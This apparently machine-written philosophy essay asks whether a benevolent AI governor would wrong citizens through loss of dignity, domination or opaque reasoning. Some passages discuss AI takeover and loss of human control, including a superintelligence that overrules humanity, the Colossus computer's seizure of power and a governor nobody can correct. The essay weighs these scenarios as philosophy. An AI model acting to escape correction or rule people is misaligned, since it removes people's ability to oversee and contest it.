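In December 1969, officials in the United States drew birth dates from a glass jar to decide which young men to draft first for the war in Vietnam. Many people opposed the draft itself, but the draw did not insult anyone, because it gave every man the same chance. Drawing dates from a jar involves no understanding of what a person is. A lottery can still treat people with respect, because the people who set it up understand that it is fair when nobody has a better claim than anyone else to be spared. This suggests that understanding is needed when people choose a procedure, and not each time it produces a result.

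Citizens who voted for the AI governor might defend their choice in the same way. But people who set up a lottery know every result it can produce and can judge in advance whether they are all fair. Citizens cannot do this for a governor that will settle thousands of questions nobody has thought of yet.

With speed cameras, human understanding also comes in afterwards. The camera applies a limit that legislators chose and that the driver could read on a sign. If she was rushing a choking child to hospital, the camera cannot take this into account, but a magistrate can hear her explanation and cancel the fine. So the camera seems acceptable partly because a human can overrule it. In the test case, the courts carry out the governor's decisions, and unless they can also overturn them, the driver has no human to turn to.

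Indifferent officials are a bigger problem for the argument. A housing officer might reject forty applications without reading the letters that came with them. He can grasp what a person is, but he doesn't use that ability. If respect requires only the ability, he has respected all forty applicants, which is absurd. If respect also requires using it, human officials violate people's dignity every day, and an AI that read each letter closely might do better.

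One possible reply is that the families can reproach the officer, who could have behaved differently and might one day need a house himself, whereas reproaching a machine would be pointless. This may well be a good objection to AI rule, but it shifts the question from whether the decider understands people to whether anyone answers for the decision.

The requirement of understanding is most convincing when a decision depends on one person's character or circumstances, such as whether a mother keeps custody of her children or a prisoner is ready for release. It is much less convincing for decisions that do not involve judging a particular person, such as setting interest rates or the height of a flood barrier. Even if the rest of the argument succeeds, then, it still allows an AI to do much of the work of governing.

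### Whether an AI can grasp what a person is

In one sense, grasping what a person is means being able to work out what she wants, fears and finds humiliating, and to respond sensibly to her reasons. The AI systems of 2026 can do much of this. If asked why a widow might refuse a generous offer for her husband's tools, they will give an answer that most people would recognise as right. They still make mistakes about people, as officials do. The governor in the test case would need to do this very well, at least if its work included custody and parole.

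Leo would call this imitation, because he thinks understanding has to include experience. Whether any AI has experiences is an open question. At the Vatican's presentation of the encyclical, Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that researchers keep finding internal states in AI models that work like joy, fear and grief, but that he did not know what this meant. *SSE Riga Associate Professor Dmitrijs Kravcenko on §99 of Magnifica Humanitas* describes one of the studies behind this remark. Anthropic's researchers identified 171 patterns of activity inside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that each correspond to an emotion and influence what the model writes.

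These patterns do not show that the model feels anything. A thermostat's reading influences the boiler without the thermostat feeling cold, and the patterns might likewise have their effects without the model feeling anything. Kravcenko also cites a 2023 report on AI consciousness that found no conscious systems but no obvious technical barrier to building one. In December 2025, Kyle Fish, who studies the welfare of AI models at Anthropic, put the chance that current models were self-aware at roughly 20%.

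It is therefore hard to defend the claim that an AI *cannot* grasp what a person is, and not just that none does yet. Leo warns in paragraph 98 that statements about AI quickly go out of date and that even its designers have a limited understanding of how it works. Kravcenko and Häggström think this warning is hard to reconcile with his confidence one paragraph later. Häggström also rejects the suggestion that a system cannot be intelligent if it only adapts to data statistically. He argues that a human brain is likewise made of particles that individually understand nothing. Leo can reply that people have souls as well as brains, but this will persuade only those who already believe it.

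Suppose, though, that the governor has no experiences and never will. It can then describe a prisoner's fear accurately without knowing what fear is like, whereas even a human judge who has never been to prison has been afraid of something. This difference is real, but it is unclear why it should make the governor's decision disrespectful if the governor listens to the prisoner, answers his arguments and gives his fear the weight it deserves. The argument therefore faces a dilemma over what it means to grasp what a person is. A sufficiently capable AI could probably do this if it means understanding her well enough to respond to her. An AI may well be unable to do it if it means having shared her kind of experience, but it is doubtful that respect requires that.

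### Death by machine

The dignity argument is most developed in the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that morality, dignity, justice and law all require a ban on automated systems deciding to take a human life. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* calls this position "Prohibitionism" and leaves open whether such weapons could ever meet a basic standard of respect.

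In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns, a former United Nations (UN) investigator of unlawful killings, considers a case very like the test case, in which autonomous weapons have become clearly better than people at choosing targets and could save many lives. He argues that the rights to life and dignity would still rule out full autonomy in the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes his view that using such weapons in policing is an "affront to human dignity".

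The dignity objection appeals to campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons because engineers cannot remove it by improving the weapons. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* contrasts it with the common complaint that these weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Better sensors might fix that problem, and the complaint also seems to imply that there is nothing wrong with a machine killing soldiers.

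Sharkey (2018) accepts that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several ways, but argues that other weapons do too, and advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. A landmine, for instance, kills whoever steps on it, and a bomber crew may never see the people below. Heyns's supporters could answer that landmines also offend dignity, and most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. The bomber is a harder case. Somebody decided to drop the bomb, but nobody considered the individuals it killed, so if dignity requires such consideration, much of modern warfare violates it.

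Governments have not agreed on a treaty on AI weapons. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution, which Løvold (2026) cites as evidence of broad support for controls on these weapons in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. In November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Halfway through the week, 98 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

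But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that the talks broke down early on 21 November. The parties agreed only to work out, again by consensus, an instrument that might not be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both Russia and the United States. A government may also want a ban because it fears accidents or an arms race, so the number of states in favour does not measure support for the dignity argument.

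Heyns's position doesn't apply directly to the AI governor. An autonomous weapon selects and kills a person, whereas the governor mostly sets taxes, budgets and safety rules, and human police carry out its orders. Someone could consistently hold that no machine may decide to kill but that a machine may decide how many hospitals to build. The closest parallel would be a governor that ordered the police to shoot a particular suspect. On Heyns's reasoning, it should not have that power, even if it made fewer mistakes than police commanders do.

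### The legal right to a human decision

European law already contains a right much like the one this argument supports. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A standard example is a bank's software rejecting a loan application with no human involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a bank cannot avoid the article simply by having an employee pass on the result.

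The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises the decision and protects her interests, or if she has given explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let her have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The exception for consent shows that European lawmakers treat the right against fully automated decisions more like a patient's right to refuse an operation, which protects her partly by letting her say yes. They do not treat such a decision like slavery, which would wrong a person even if she had agreed to it. Legislators may be wrong about morality, and some have taken a stricter view. French law forbids courts to base a judgment of someone's conduct on automated processing that evaluates their personality, and makes no exception for consent.

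If a person can waive the right to a human decision, a citizen who wants the AI governor to decide her case does not betray her own dignity. But she cannot waive the right for her neighbour. If a majority votes for the governor, those who voted against it have not explicitly consented, so the consent exception would not cover them. A parliament could instead use the exception for decisions authorised by law, which does not require each person's agreement, but the law would have to include safeguards.

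### Whether dignity adds anything to autonomy

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* (2003) that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either vague slogans or restatements of respect for persons and their autonomy. Doctors already know that they must obtain consent, keep confidences and avoid abusing patients, and calling this "dignity" adds nothing. If she is right, citizens who object to AI rule on grounds of dignity should say which of their choices it would take away.

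Waldron dismisses Macklin rather quickly. He suggests that she has little interest in analysing the word "dignity" and is annoyed by the conclusions Catholics use it to support, for instance about stem cell research. Even if that were true, it would not show that she was wrong.

A better answer to Macklin is that some wrongs do not take away anyone's choices. Nurses who laugh at a patient with advanced dementia wrong her, although she may have few choices left to respect. Macklin could call this abuse and a failure to respect persons, in which case the disagreement is mostly about words. It still matters that the wrong is not a loss of autonomy. Similarly, the AI governor might reject a man's claim for a disability pension without hearing him. He could complain about this treatment even if it left his personal autonomy intact.

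This complaint does not necessarily justify refusing the governor, because the governor could give him a hearing. It could listen to each of 10 million citizens for as long as they liked and answer every point, which no human tribunal has time to do. A citizen who still objected would have to argue that a machine's attention does not count as attention, and that argument again depends on what an AI can grasp.

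### Whether an AI could have dignity

Kant ascribed dignity to morality and to humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality", rather than to the human species as such. He held that his moral principles applied to all rational beings. If an AI could recognise moral reasons and act on them, it would have dignity on the same grounds as a person, and rejecting it as a ruler merely because it was not human would be a prejudice.

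The strength of this objection depends on the kind of AI governor. If the governor is an agent with moral capacities, it is a person in Kant's sense and can presumably grasp what a person is, so the argument from objectification fails. If it is an optimiser that only calculates scores, it lacks a person's dignity, and the argument may still apply. The fact that it is made of silicon does not settle the matter in either case. Even if the governor has dignity, that does not give it a right to rule, since every citizen has dignity and none may command the others because of it.

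Basing dignity on moral capacity also raises the familiar problem that infants and people with severe mental disabilities may lack that capacity. Waldron borrows an answer from John Locke, who said that children are not born *in* a state of full equality but are born *to* it, like the heir to a title. This works better for infants than for people who will never develop the capacity.

Someone who bases dignity on the image of God, or on human relationships as Harcourt does, avoids this problem and can also deny that an AI has human dignity. But these are accounts of who deserves respect. Showing that only a being with human dignity can treat people with respect would take a further argument, which neither Leo nor Harcourt gives.

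### The people who would otherwise have lived

If the country in the test case refuses the governor, 20,000 more people will die early every year, and each of them has dignity too. Under Kant's distinction between price and dignity, neither the 30% rise in incomes nor any larger one could make up for treating people as objects, because money has only a price. But the country can't dismiss the deaths in the same way, because the people who would die are as irreplaceable as the people who would have to obey.

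If dignity is a value that people should protect wherever they can, it may be a reason to accept the governor. If it is a limit on how people may treat each other, as in Waldron's account and Kant's rule about means, then a country that declines the governor does not obviously cross that limit, because it neither kills the people who die nor uses them as a means. The German court that cited dignity when it forbade the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners was ruling on whom the state may kill and did not address how many people it must save.

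When we let people die, we can still be treating them as if they did not matter. If officials left ambulances in the garage because they disliked the colour, the families of the dead could complain about dignity as well as incompetence. Whether refusing the governor is similar depends on the reason for refusing. A country that turned the governor down out of distaste for machines could offer little justification to a widow whose husband would have lived under it. It could offer more if he had taken part in the decision and preferred the risk. But that justification would not apply to the children among the 20,000, or to those who voted for the governor and lost.

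Dignity also gives the country a reason to look for ways of saving these people without making anyone obey a machine. Officials could ask the governor for advice while still hearing citizens and making the decisions themselves. They might ignore some of that advice, as Adelstein expects. But if following the rest prevented 15,000 of the deaths, refusing to be ruled would result in 5,000 deaths a year instead of 20,000.

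## Living under the power of a benevolent superior

Citizens can't ignore an AI governor that rules them, as they could if it only advised them. Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic rather than the American party, think this can make citizens unfree however well the governor treats them. They object to domination, a word that comes from *dominus*, the master of a Roman slave.

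### The kind slave owner

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave this idea its standard modern form in *Republicanism* (1997). On his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit counts it as interference to remove an option, penalize it, deceive someone about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these.

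The usual illustration is a slave whose kind owner lets him choose his work, travel and marry, and has no intention of stopping him. Republican philosophers say this slave is unfree because he does all these things by permission, which his owner could withdraw tomorrow. He would be free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes. In Pettit's modern equivalent, an employer could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time.

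Interference is not always domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking up the drinks. If the alcoholic can get the key back by asking for it, he controls the friend's power over him. Laws interfere with everybody, and Pettit thinks people can be free under them only if they can effectively contest what the government does, in court, in the press or in the street. They won't always win, but a woman who ends up living beside a new prison should have good reason to think she had bad luck, not that the authorities were against her.

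Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test". Free people can look each other in the eye, because nobody's power over them gives them good reason for fear or deference. A poor man can pass this test with a rich one if the law protects him well enough that he has no need to flatter.

If citizens in the test case can remove the governor, they hold its power in check, much as the alcoholic does with his friend. If they can't, the governor is in the same position as the kind slave owner, even though it saves 20,000 lives each year. A vote would not fully satisfy Pettit, though, because a majority might be content while the governor treated one man unfairly. The factory owner who thinks his pollution limit rests on a mistake also needs somewhere to appeal.

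An obvious objection is that a power nobody will ever misuse does no harm. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes a version of it from Jeremy Waldron, who holds that the prospect of interference matters, not the mere potential for it. The test case stipulates that the governor will go on performing well, so there is no prospect of its doing harm. Pettit replies that people under someone's power have two separate grounds for concern: the chance that the powerful party will turn on them, which shrinks as its goodwill becomes more reliable, and the fact that they are in its power at all, which remains however reliable that goodwill is. The republican objection to the governor therefore depends on accepting the second ground.

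### Why a friendly AI might still be a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this lucky outcome would be a disaster. A dog that is free to roam the house can run and play only as long as its owner allows it. In Sparrow's view, a superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human, would leave us unfree even if it were friendly, though researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly ask how to make it friendly.

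He tests this against increasingly friendly machines. An AI that interfered in our lives only when this was good for us would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one.

Suppose a superintelligence asked us what we wanted and then did it. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and must lose its power if it fails to convince them. Ultimately, that means they can overthrow it. People who worry about superintelligence assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If so, it might choose to listen to us, but we could not force it to.

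Sparrow admits that the case of an AI that would never want to harm us pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks it would dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to.

He thinks an AI would leave us free only if it *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that we could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether anything with such limits would be an agent. Fixing its aims would also be dangerous, since its idea of our interests might come to differ from ours, with no way to correct it.

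An AI that never wants to harm us differs from one that never could want to, and the difference matters a great deal because of what "arbitrary" means in accounts of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination notes that some philosophers call power arbitrary when the interests of the people under it do not limit it, and others when it is simply unconstrained. In 1997 Pettit wrote that a choice is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track what people's interests require by their own judgement. He later defined arbitrary interference as interference that the person subjected to it does not control.

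A governor designed so that it had to serve people's interests as they themselves saw them would pass the earlier test, but it would fail the later one if they couldn't correct it. Sparrow relies on the earlier idea when he says that a suitably limited AI would preserve our freedom, and on something closer to the later one when he says that we must be able to resist. A republican has to choose between them. If the test is control, even a perfectly designed governor dominates people who can't remove it.

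Sparrow's use of the eyeball test fits the test case less well. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats work to please their owners. He compares this to how many women and employees learn to anticipate the wishes of someone with power over them. But the governor in the test case gains nothing from flattery, and citizens who know this have no reason to flatter it.

Sparrow allows that in some circumstances we should agree to become an AI's pets. The benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed", and we should see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise. So he does not hold that freedom from domination outweighs everything, and it remains open whether saving 20,000 lives a year would be enough.

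### Should we hope that God does not exist?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers Sparrow by setting out his argument in steps:

1. We ought to want freedom.
2. Wanting freedom means wanting nothing to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so wanting nothing to dominate us means not wanting one to exist.
4. So we ought not to want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

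Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God as the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes him: all-knowing, all-powerful, and perfectly good because nothing irrational influences him. Each of Sparrow's reasons seems to apply to God too. God would interfere only for good reasons, but we would have no control over his interference. We could not overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. Believers cannot avoid this problem by saying that God is not really an agent because he is unable to want evil. A decent person is unable to want to torture a child for fun, and she is still an agent.

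Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God. Luck expects that people who want God to exist will instead reject one of the argument's premises.

Some people would accept the conclusion. In *The Last Word* (1997), the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that he hoped there was no God and did not want the universe to be like that. A person might also be content to live under a power that was always there but object to creating a new one. The citizens in the test case decide whether to set up the governor, whereas nobody decides whether God exists.

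Luck avoids the conclusion by rejecting the first premise, which he supports with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence gives humanity technologies that slowly corrupt it. To protect its luxuries, humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests and stops humanity. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it.

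He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, not maximal freedom. We would be as free as possible under a superior that could overrule us but did so only when that was right. It would not stop every wrong, because interfering also has drawbacks. It would not intervene if a parent scolded a child slightly too harshly, but it would if a parent burned the child with a cigarette.

Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents inevitably have some arbitrary power over their children. Removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need, so she calls for raising them in the least dominating way. Luck claims that if a friendly superintelligence were bad, the loss of freedom would not be what made it bad, provided the right kind of agent caused the loss. He does not claim that adults are like children, or that a friendly superintelligence would be good on the whole.

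Luck's examples give good reason to think that other things can outweigh domination, which Sparrow had already conceded, but not that domination by a good agent is harmless. Luck himself says that the AI's interference has to be worth "the cost of compromising our freedom", which implies that compromising our freedom is a real loss. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an amputation to save her life still loses a leg, even though she has chosen well.

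Both futures also involve people who are about to commit an atrocity against others. On Pettit's account, domination is clearly objectionable only when it threatens a person's basic liberties, such as speaking, associating and moving house. A liberty counts as basic only if everyone can enjoy it at once, so exterminating aliens does not qualify. An AI that could only prevent exterminations would hardly dominate anybody in the way that worries republicans. Luck's AI is objectionable because the same strength would let it stop people from speaking or moving house, and the two futures give no reason to want an AI to have that power.

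The governor in the test case mostly saves its citizens from illness, accidents and their own bad policies. Gheaus's standard suggests that if a governor citizens could remove saved as many lives as one they could not remove, nothing would justify the more dominating arrangement. Luck does not draw this conclusion.

### Officials with moods and machines without

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) also start from Pettit's definition, but conclude that governments should hand more decisions to machines. They use "rule by automation" to mean any system that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law.

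They think that the rule of law reduces domination because it stops officials from doing whatever they please. But laws are often vague, and somebody has to apply them. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has considerable choice about whom to search. Even if citizens wrote the rule together, trust the police and can complain afterwards, the person being searched is still at the mercy of the officer's judgement. Pettit would accept such discretion under the right conditions, partly because no state could run without any. Sparks and Jayaram answer that a state could now eliminate much of it.

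Some defenders of AI rule argue that an automated system cannot dominate anyone because it has no will or intentions of its own. They add that it applies the same rules to everyone, so people can plan their lives around them, and that it has no moods, so nobody has to be polite to it to get a permit.

This argument covers only part of what the AI governor does. Sparks and Jayaram write about how a state applies its laws, and they want the people's representatives to set up the system. If a parliament sets the pension rules and a machine pays the pensions, the machine removes a clerk's discretion but leaves parliament in charge. If the governor also writes the rules, it removes parliament's discretion and gains a great deal of its own.

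Sparks and Jayaram also feel uneasy about a machine sending someone to prison, perhaps because nobody can meaningfully blame it. They set aside highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will as remote from their concerns, but that is the AI that concerns Sparrow, so the two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Sparrow's superintelligence dominates because it is an agent with its own wishes, whereas Sparks and Jayaram's system is not an agent and so cannot dominate.

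### Whether the governor is an agent

Republicans have never required a dominator to be conscious. They think a company or a state can dominate people, though neither has experiences. So on their view, we don't need to know whether an AI is conscious to decide whether it can dominate people.

Pettit counts any system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal as circumstances change, guided by how it represents its surroundings. He distinguishes agents that make plans from agents that only follow them. For example, a local council that wants to reduce danger to the public has to work out what to do about each new hazard. The lifeguards it hires follow ready plans, with a different one for a swimmer who is caught in a rip current, has cramp, or is drifting towards the rocks.

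Pettit uses these examples to explain how groups act, but they also help us understand machines. An optimiser that works out how to prevent deaths in situations nobody foresaw is more like the council, and it is an agent by Pettit's definition. He adds that a party can dominate only if it is aware of its power. An optimiser must at least represent its available actions and their effects in order to score them. Whether this counts as awareness is debatable, but a council's awareness is little more than what its members know and its files record about its powers.

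A governor that applies published rules is more like the lifeguards. That does not make it harmless. Pettit says lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A program that must judge whether a claimant has made "reasonable efforts" to find work also has some of the police officer's discretion, even if it has no moods.

Sparks and Jayaram could reply that agency in this thin sense is not enough, since a machine has no ends of its own and serves only the ends people gave it. In that case, citizens need to know who those people are.

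### The people who can rewrite it

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that the people who develop and deploy AI systems in fields such as healthcare already dominate those whom the systems affect. The developers' decisions shape other people's lives, the systems are often so opaque that nobody can hold the developers accountable, and social structures give the developers more power while making it harder for everyone else to challenge them. Hamilton makes a similar case about the companies behind social media and online advertising.

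Sparks and Jayaram accept that this can happen. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, and customers can't influence or contest it, the algorithm simply carries out the bankers' will. They therefore set conditions on rule by automation. The people's representatives, or those they delegate to, must introduce the system. Citizens must be able to appeal its decisions, and it must rely only on considerations that everyone can accept. Hamilton takes this to mean that their view is compatible with his.

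In the test case, nobody has captured the governor, but that is not enough for a republican. Suppose three engineers hold passwords that would let them rewrite the governor's aims, but they are honest and never use the passwords. They are in the same position as the kind slave owner, and ten million people depend on their staying honest. Citizens would be free of this power only if nobody could rewrite the governor without the citizens' agreement.

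Suppose the engineers destroy the passwords and every other means of changing the governor. If the governor is not an agent, nobody dominates the citizens any more. It limits what they can do, as a flooding river limits people in a valley, but it is not their master. Losing all human control over the machine would therefore have made the citizens freer, which is hard to believe when the machine sends police to people's doors. Either the governor is an agent, or people can be dominated without anyone dominating them.

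### Domination without a dominator

Gädeke argues that domination can exist without a dominator. She imagines a mugger in a park who could rob anyone there. In a society that punishes mugging, she argues, he is dangerous but dominates nobody, because his power depends on a lucky opportunity and gives him no higher standing than his victims. In a sexist society that tolerates men mugging women, he does dominate the women he has noticed, because other people's attitudes sustain his power over them and would give any other man the same power.

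A woman in that society might avoid men altogether, working at a women's helpline and living in a women's housing project. No particular man has power over her, but she still lives under norms that mark her as someone whose word counts for less, and she can't change them. Gädeke calls this systemic domination.

Gädeke's account does not clearly cover the citizens of the test case, although they live under rules that they cannot shape. She does not think that the system itself has power beyond the people who act within it, and her example depends on norms that raise men above women. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, points out that by systemic domination she cannot simply mean being subject to norms that one does not control, since the men would then suffer it too, and she says that they do not. Gädeke could call the governor's rule domination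 if he gave one region's complaints less weight than another's, but this is harder when all ten million citizens are equally powerless.

Her account is more useful if the governor is an agent. She sets aside the possibility of a god or an alien strong enough to dominate people without anyone's support. The governor does depend on support, because officials, courts and police carry out its decisions. Like the mugger in the sexist society, it has power over a citizen because many other people go along with it.

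### Being beneath a person, and being beneath a machine

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with having a master. *The Pecking Order* (Kolodny, 2023) argues that much of our political thinking rests on a concern that nobody should stand above or below anyone else. Neither our interest in better lives nor our rights against invasion (roughly, interference with our bodies or property) fully expl
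ains ordinary complaints about power. *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (Kolodny, 2022) suggests that the remainder is a claim against standing in a relation of inferiority "to another natural individual".

An AI is not a natural individual, so on this view nobody can be its inferior in the relevant sense. The citizens in the test case may therefore have very little to complain about. The AI governor invades their bodies and property no more than an ordinary state does, improves their lives, and puts no human being above them.

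Sparks and Jayaram draw on Kolodny's earlier work to reach a similar conclusion. Kolodny wrote favourably of inherited laws because the dead cannot be our social superiors, and Sparks and Jayaram say that automated systems cannot be either. A lottery treats people as equals by giving none of them any influence over the result, and the governor likewise gives no citizen any influence over its decisions.

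This would not excuse the three engineers, who are natural individuals with far more power than anyone else. Not all philosophers who care about equal relations welcome machines in government. In *Dehumanising Borders*, Branford objects to using AI in border controls on the grounds of equal relations.

The computer in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) makes a cruder version of this argument. It takes over the world after the scientist Charles Forbin irrevocably gives it control of America's missile defences. Sci-fi interfaces' *Overview — Colossus* (2019) transcribes its closing speech. The computer promises that famine, overpopulation and disease will end under its absolute authority, and predicts that people will come to defend it out of self-interest. "Freedom is an illusion," it tells them. "All you lose is the emotion of pride." It adds that domination by a computer hurts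 human pride less than domination by other humans, and Forbin answers, "Never."

The remark about pride is plausible, since many people would rather lose at chess to a computer than to a relative, and it is close to Kolodny's view. But the ruling computer also claims that people lose nothing except pride under its rule, and Kolodny does not go that far. According to Pettit, Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, but finds inferiority to a person the more obvious wrong. Kolodny could also condemn the computer for ruling by nuclear threat. The governor in the test case makes no such threats, so whether anything is wrong with its rule depends much more on whether Pettit or Kolodny is right.

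### Pettit's reply to Kolodny

In a paper for a New York University colloquium in September 2026, Pettit argues that Kolodny has identified a separate complaint rather than given a better account of the republican one. Kolodny says words like "mastery" and "servitude" are about rank, while Pettit thinks they are about power. A slave may well resent ranking below his master, but his more pressing complaint is that his master can do what he likes to him. Pettit grants that the examples cannot settle the matter, because slavery is wrong for so many reasons that each side can use it.

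Pettit's main objection is that Kolodny's account of inferiority depends too much on how people feel and behave. On that account, one person is subordinate to another only if the stronger one uses or welcomes his power, or the weaker one submits to it. Pettit applies this to Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law gives Torvald power over Nora. If subordination were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it by being full of goodwill and regretting his power. Nora could also solve it by becoming defiant, and might be to blame if she didn't. Republicans say that she remains in his power until the law changes.

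Pettit is slightly unfair to Kolodny here, since Kolodny also wants laws that protect wives and employees. But the example does show how the two views differ over a well-meaning ruler. If human ministers announced all the governor's decisions as their own, and nobody else knew it existed, the citizens could not feel inferior to it or submit to it. Pettit would still say that they were in its power if it was an agent they could not control, and that they would be right to feel wronged if they found out.

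He also insists that a dominator need not be a person. A state cannot be anyone's social superior, but it can dominate people because it can have a will and impose it on them. The same seems true of an AI that meets the same definition of an agent. If so, the computer in the film would be wrong to think that its rule was easier to justify because it was not human.

Kolodny objects that this makes domination inescapable, because any group of strangers might band together against you. Pettit answers by distinguishing an agent that has power over you now from one that might come to exist. An AI adviser with no control over officials or police does not dominate anyone yet, but it may one day acquire such control, which is a reason to be careful. Sparrow's superintelligence, by contrast, could seize control whenever it chose, so it would dominate people even if they had only ever asked it for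 advice. This is why Sparrow objects to creating it at all, not just to letting it rule.

Kolodny also doubts that giving citizens control over their rulers would solve the problem. If the people together can check a government, they could stop checking it and let it act against someone they dislike, so each citizen would have a new master in the people as a whole. Pettit compares the people to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road. That doesn't mean they could together attack cyclists, because they have no shared plan for doing so. Similarly, an election lets citizens replace a government without giving them a joint plan for persecuting a neighbour.

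The same point counts against a governor that people can remove only in theory. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie thought that a people could bring down a tyrant simply by ceasing to obey. Pettit calls this a fallacy, because each person will stop obeying only if he can expect the others to stop too, and he has no way of knowing when they will. Officials and police carry out all of the AI governor's orders, so in principle they could quickly end its rule by refusing. But without an agreed procedure for dismissing it, they might all want it gone and still carry out its orders.

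## Reasons people can understand and rulers who answer for themselves

To contest a decision, citizens need to know the reasons for it and need someone who has to answer to them. An AI governor might provide neither, even if its decisions were excellent.

### Public reason and two kinds of opacity

Suppose an AI governor closes the maternity ward in a small town. It might explain that the ward has too few births for its midwives to keep up their skills, and that more babies survive at a hospital forty minutes away. Residents could check both claims, and they could argue that the governor gives too little weight to the journey. If the governor announced only that closing the ward was best, they would have no reasons to check or dispute.

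Public reason requires rulers to offer reasons that citizens can understand and accept. In the best-known version, John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and people can't endorse reasons they can't follow. Rost adds a different demand from Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate law must come from discussion among free and equal citizens. A governor that explained the closure perfectly could meet Rawls's demand and still fail Habermas's, because it would have made the decision outside that discussion.

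A ruler's reasons may be hidden, like the workings of COMPAS, or people may be unable to understand them even when the ruler publishes them. Rost expects that people would usually be unable to understand a vastly more capable governor, because its advantage would come from reasoning they cannot do.

This seems hasty, because an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. It is very difficult to work out which two large prime numbers somebody multiplied to get a given result, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them. The governor might find a route for a flood channel that no engineer had considered but any engineer could see was better. But a decision that balances thousands of small effects on health, travel and jobs may have no such quick check.

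### Danaher's argument from opacity

The standard argument that opaque government is illegitimate comes from Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*. Algocracy is government in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit people's part in them. Danaher does not mean that computers seize power. He has in mind systems like those that search financial records and tell a tax office whom to audit. Many people worry that such systems collect their data secretly, but his concern is that citizens cannot understand the grounds on which the systems decide. He models his argument on Estlund's case against epistocracy:

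1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher thinks that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. Cruelty to witnesses would be wrong even if it made verdicts more accurate, and a respectful procedure would be unacceptable if it produced terrible decisions. He also thinks that if the state is to treat a taxpayer as a moral equal, she must be able to examine and challenge the factors its system uses to pick out likely tax evaders. She doesn't have to follow every calculation, but she needs to know more than the system's purpose.

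To show how people lose this ability, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where software puts each item on any free shelf, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they cannot find anything unless the software directs them. Danaher fears that government could gradually become like this, as officials adopt systems that are easy to follow and then let them grow more complex. Keeping the systems understandable would be difficult because companies and agencies have reasons to keep them secret, people often cannot tell why a program that learns from data reached a result, and each new program interacts with many older ones.

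Danaher considers the suspicion that the programmers are the real rulers. He answers that the systems may become too complex for even the programmers to understand, and that if the programmers do understand them, rule by programmers is just another epistocracy.

The claim that legitimacy requires understanding is the easiest to doubt, since few citizens can follow the models a central bank uses to set interest rates. Danaher accepts that people already depend on experts, but he sees this as a compromise we should probably overcome if we can. His standard counts against existing governments too, though less heavily. It counts against the AI governor mainly in the version of the test case where the governor is opaque. If people can understand the governor, only the demand for participation still counts against it.

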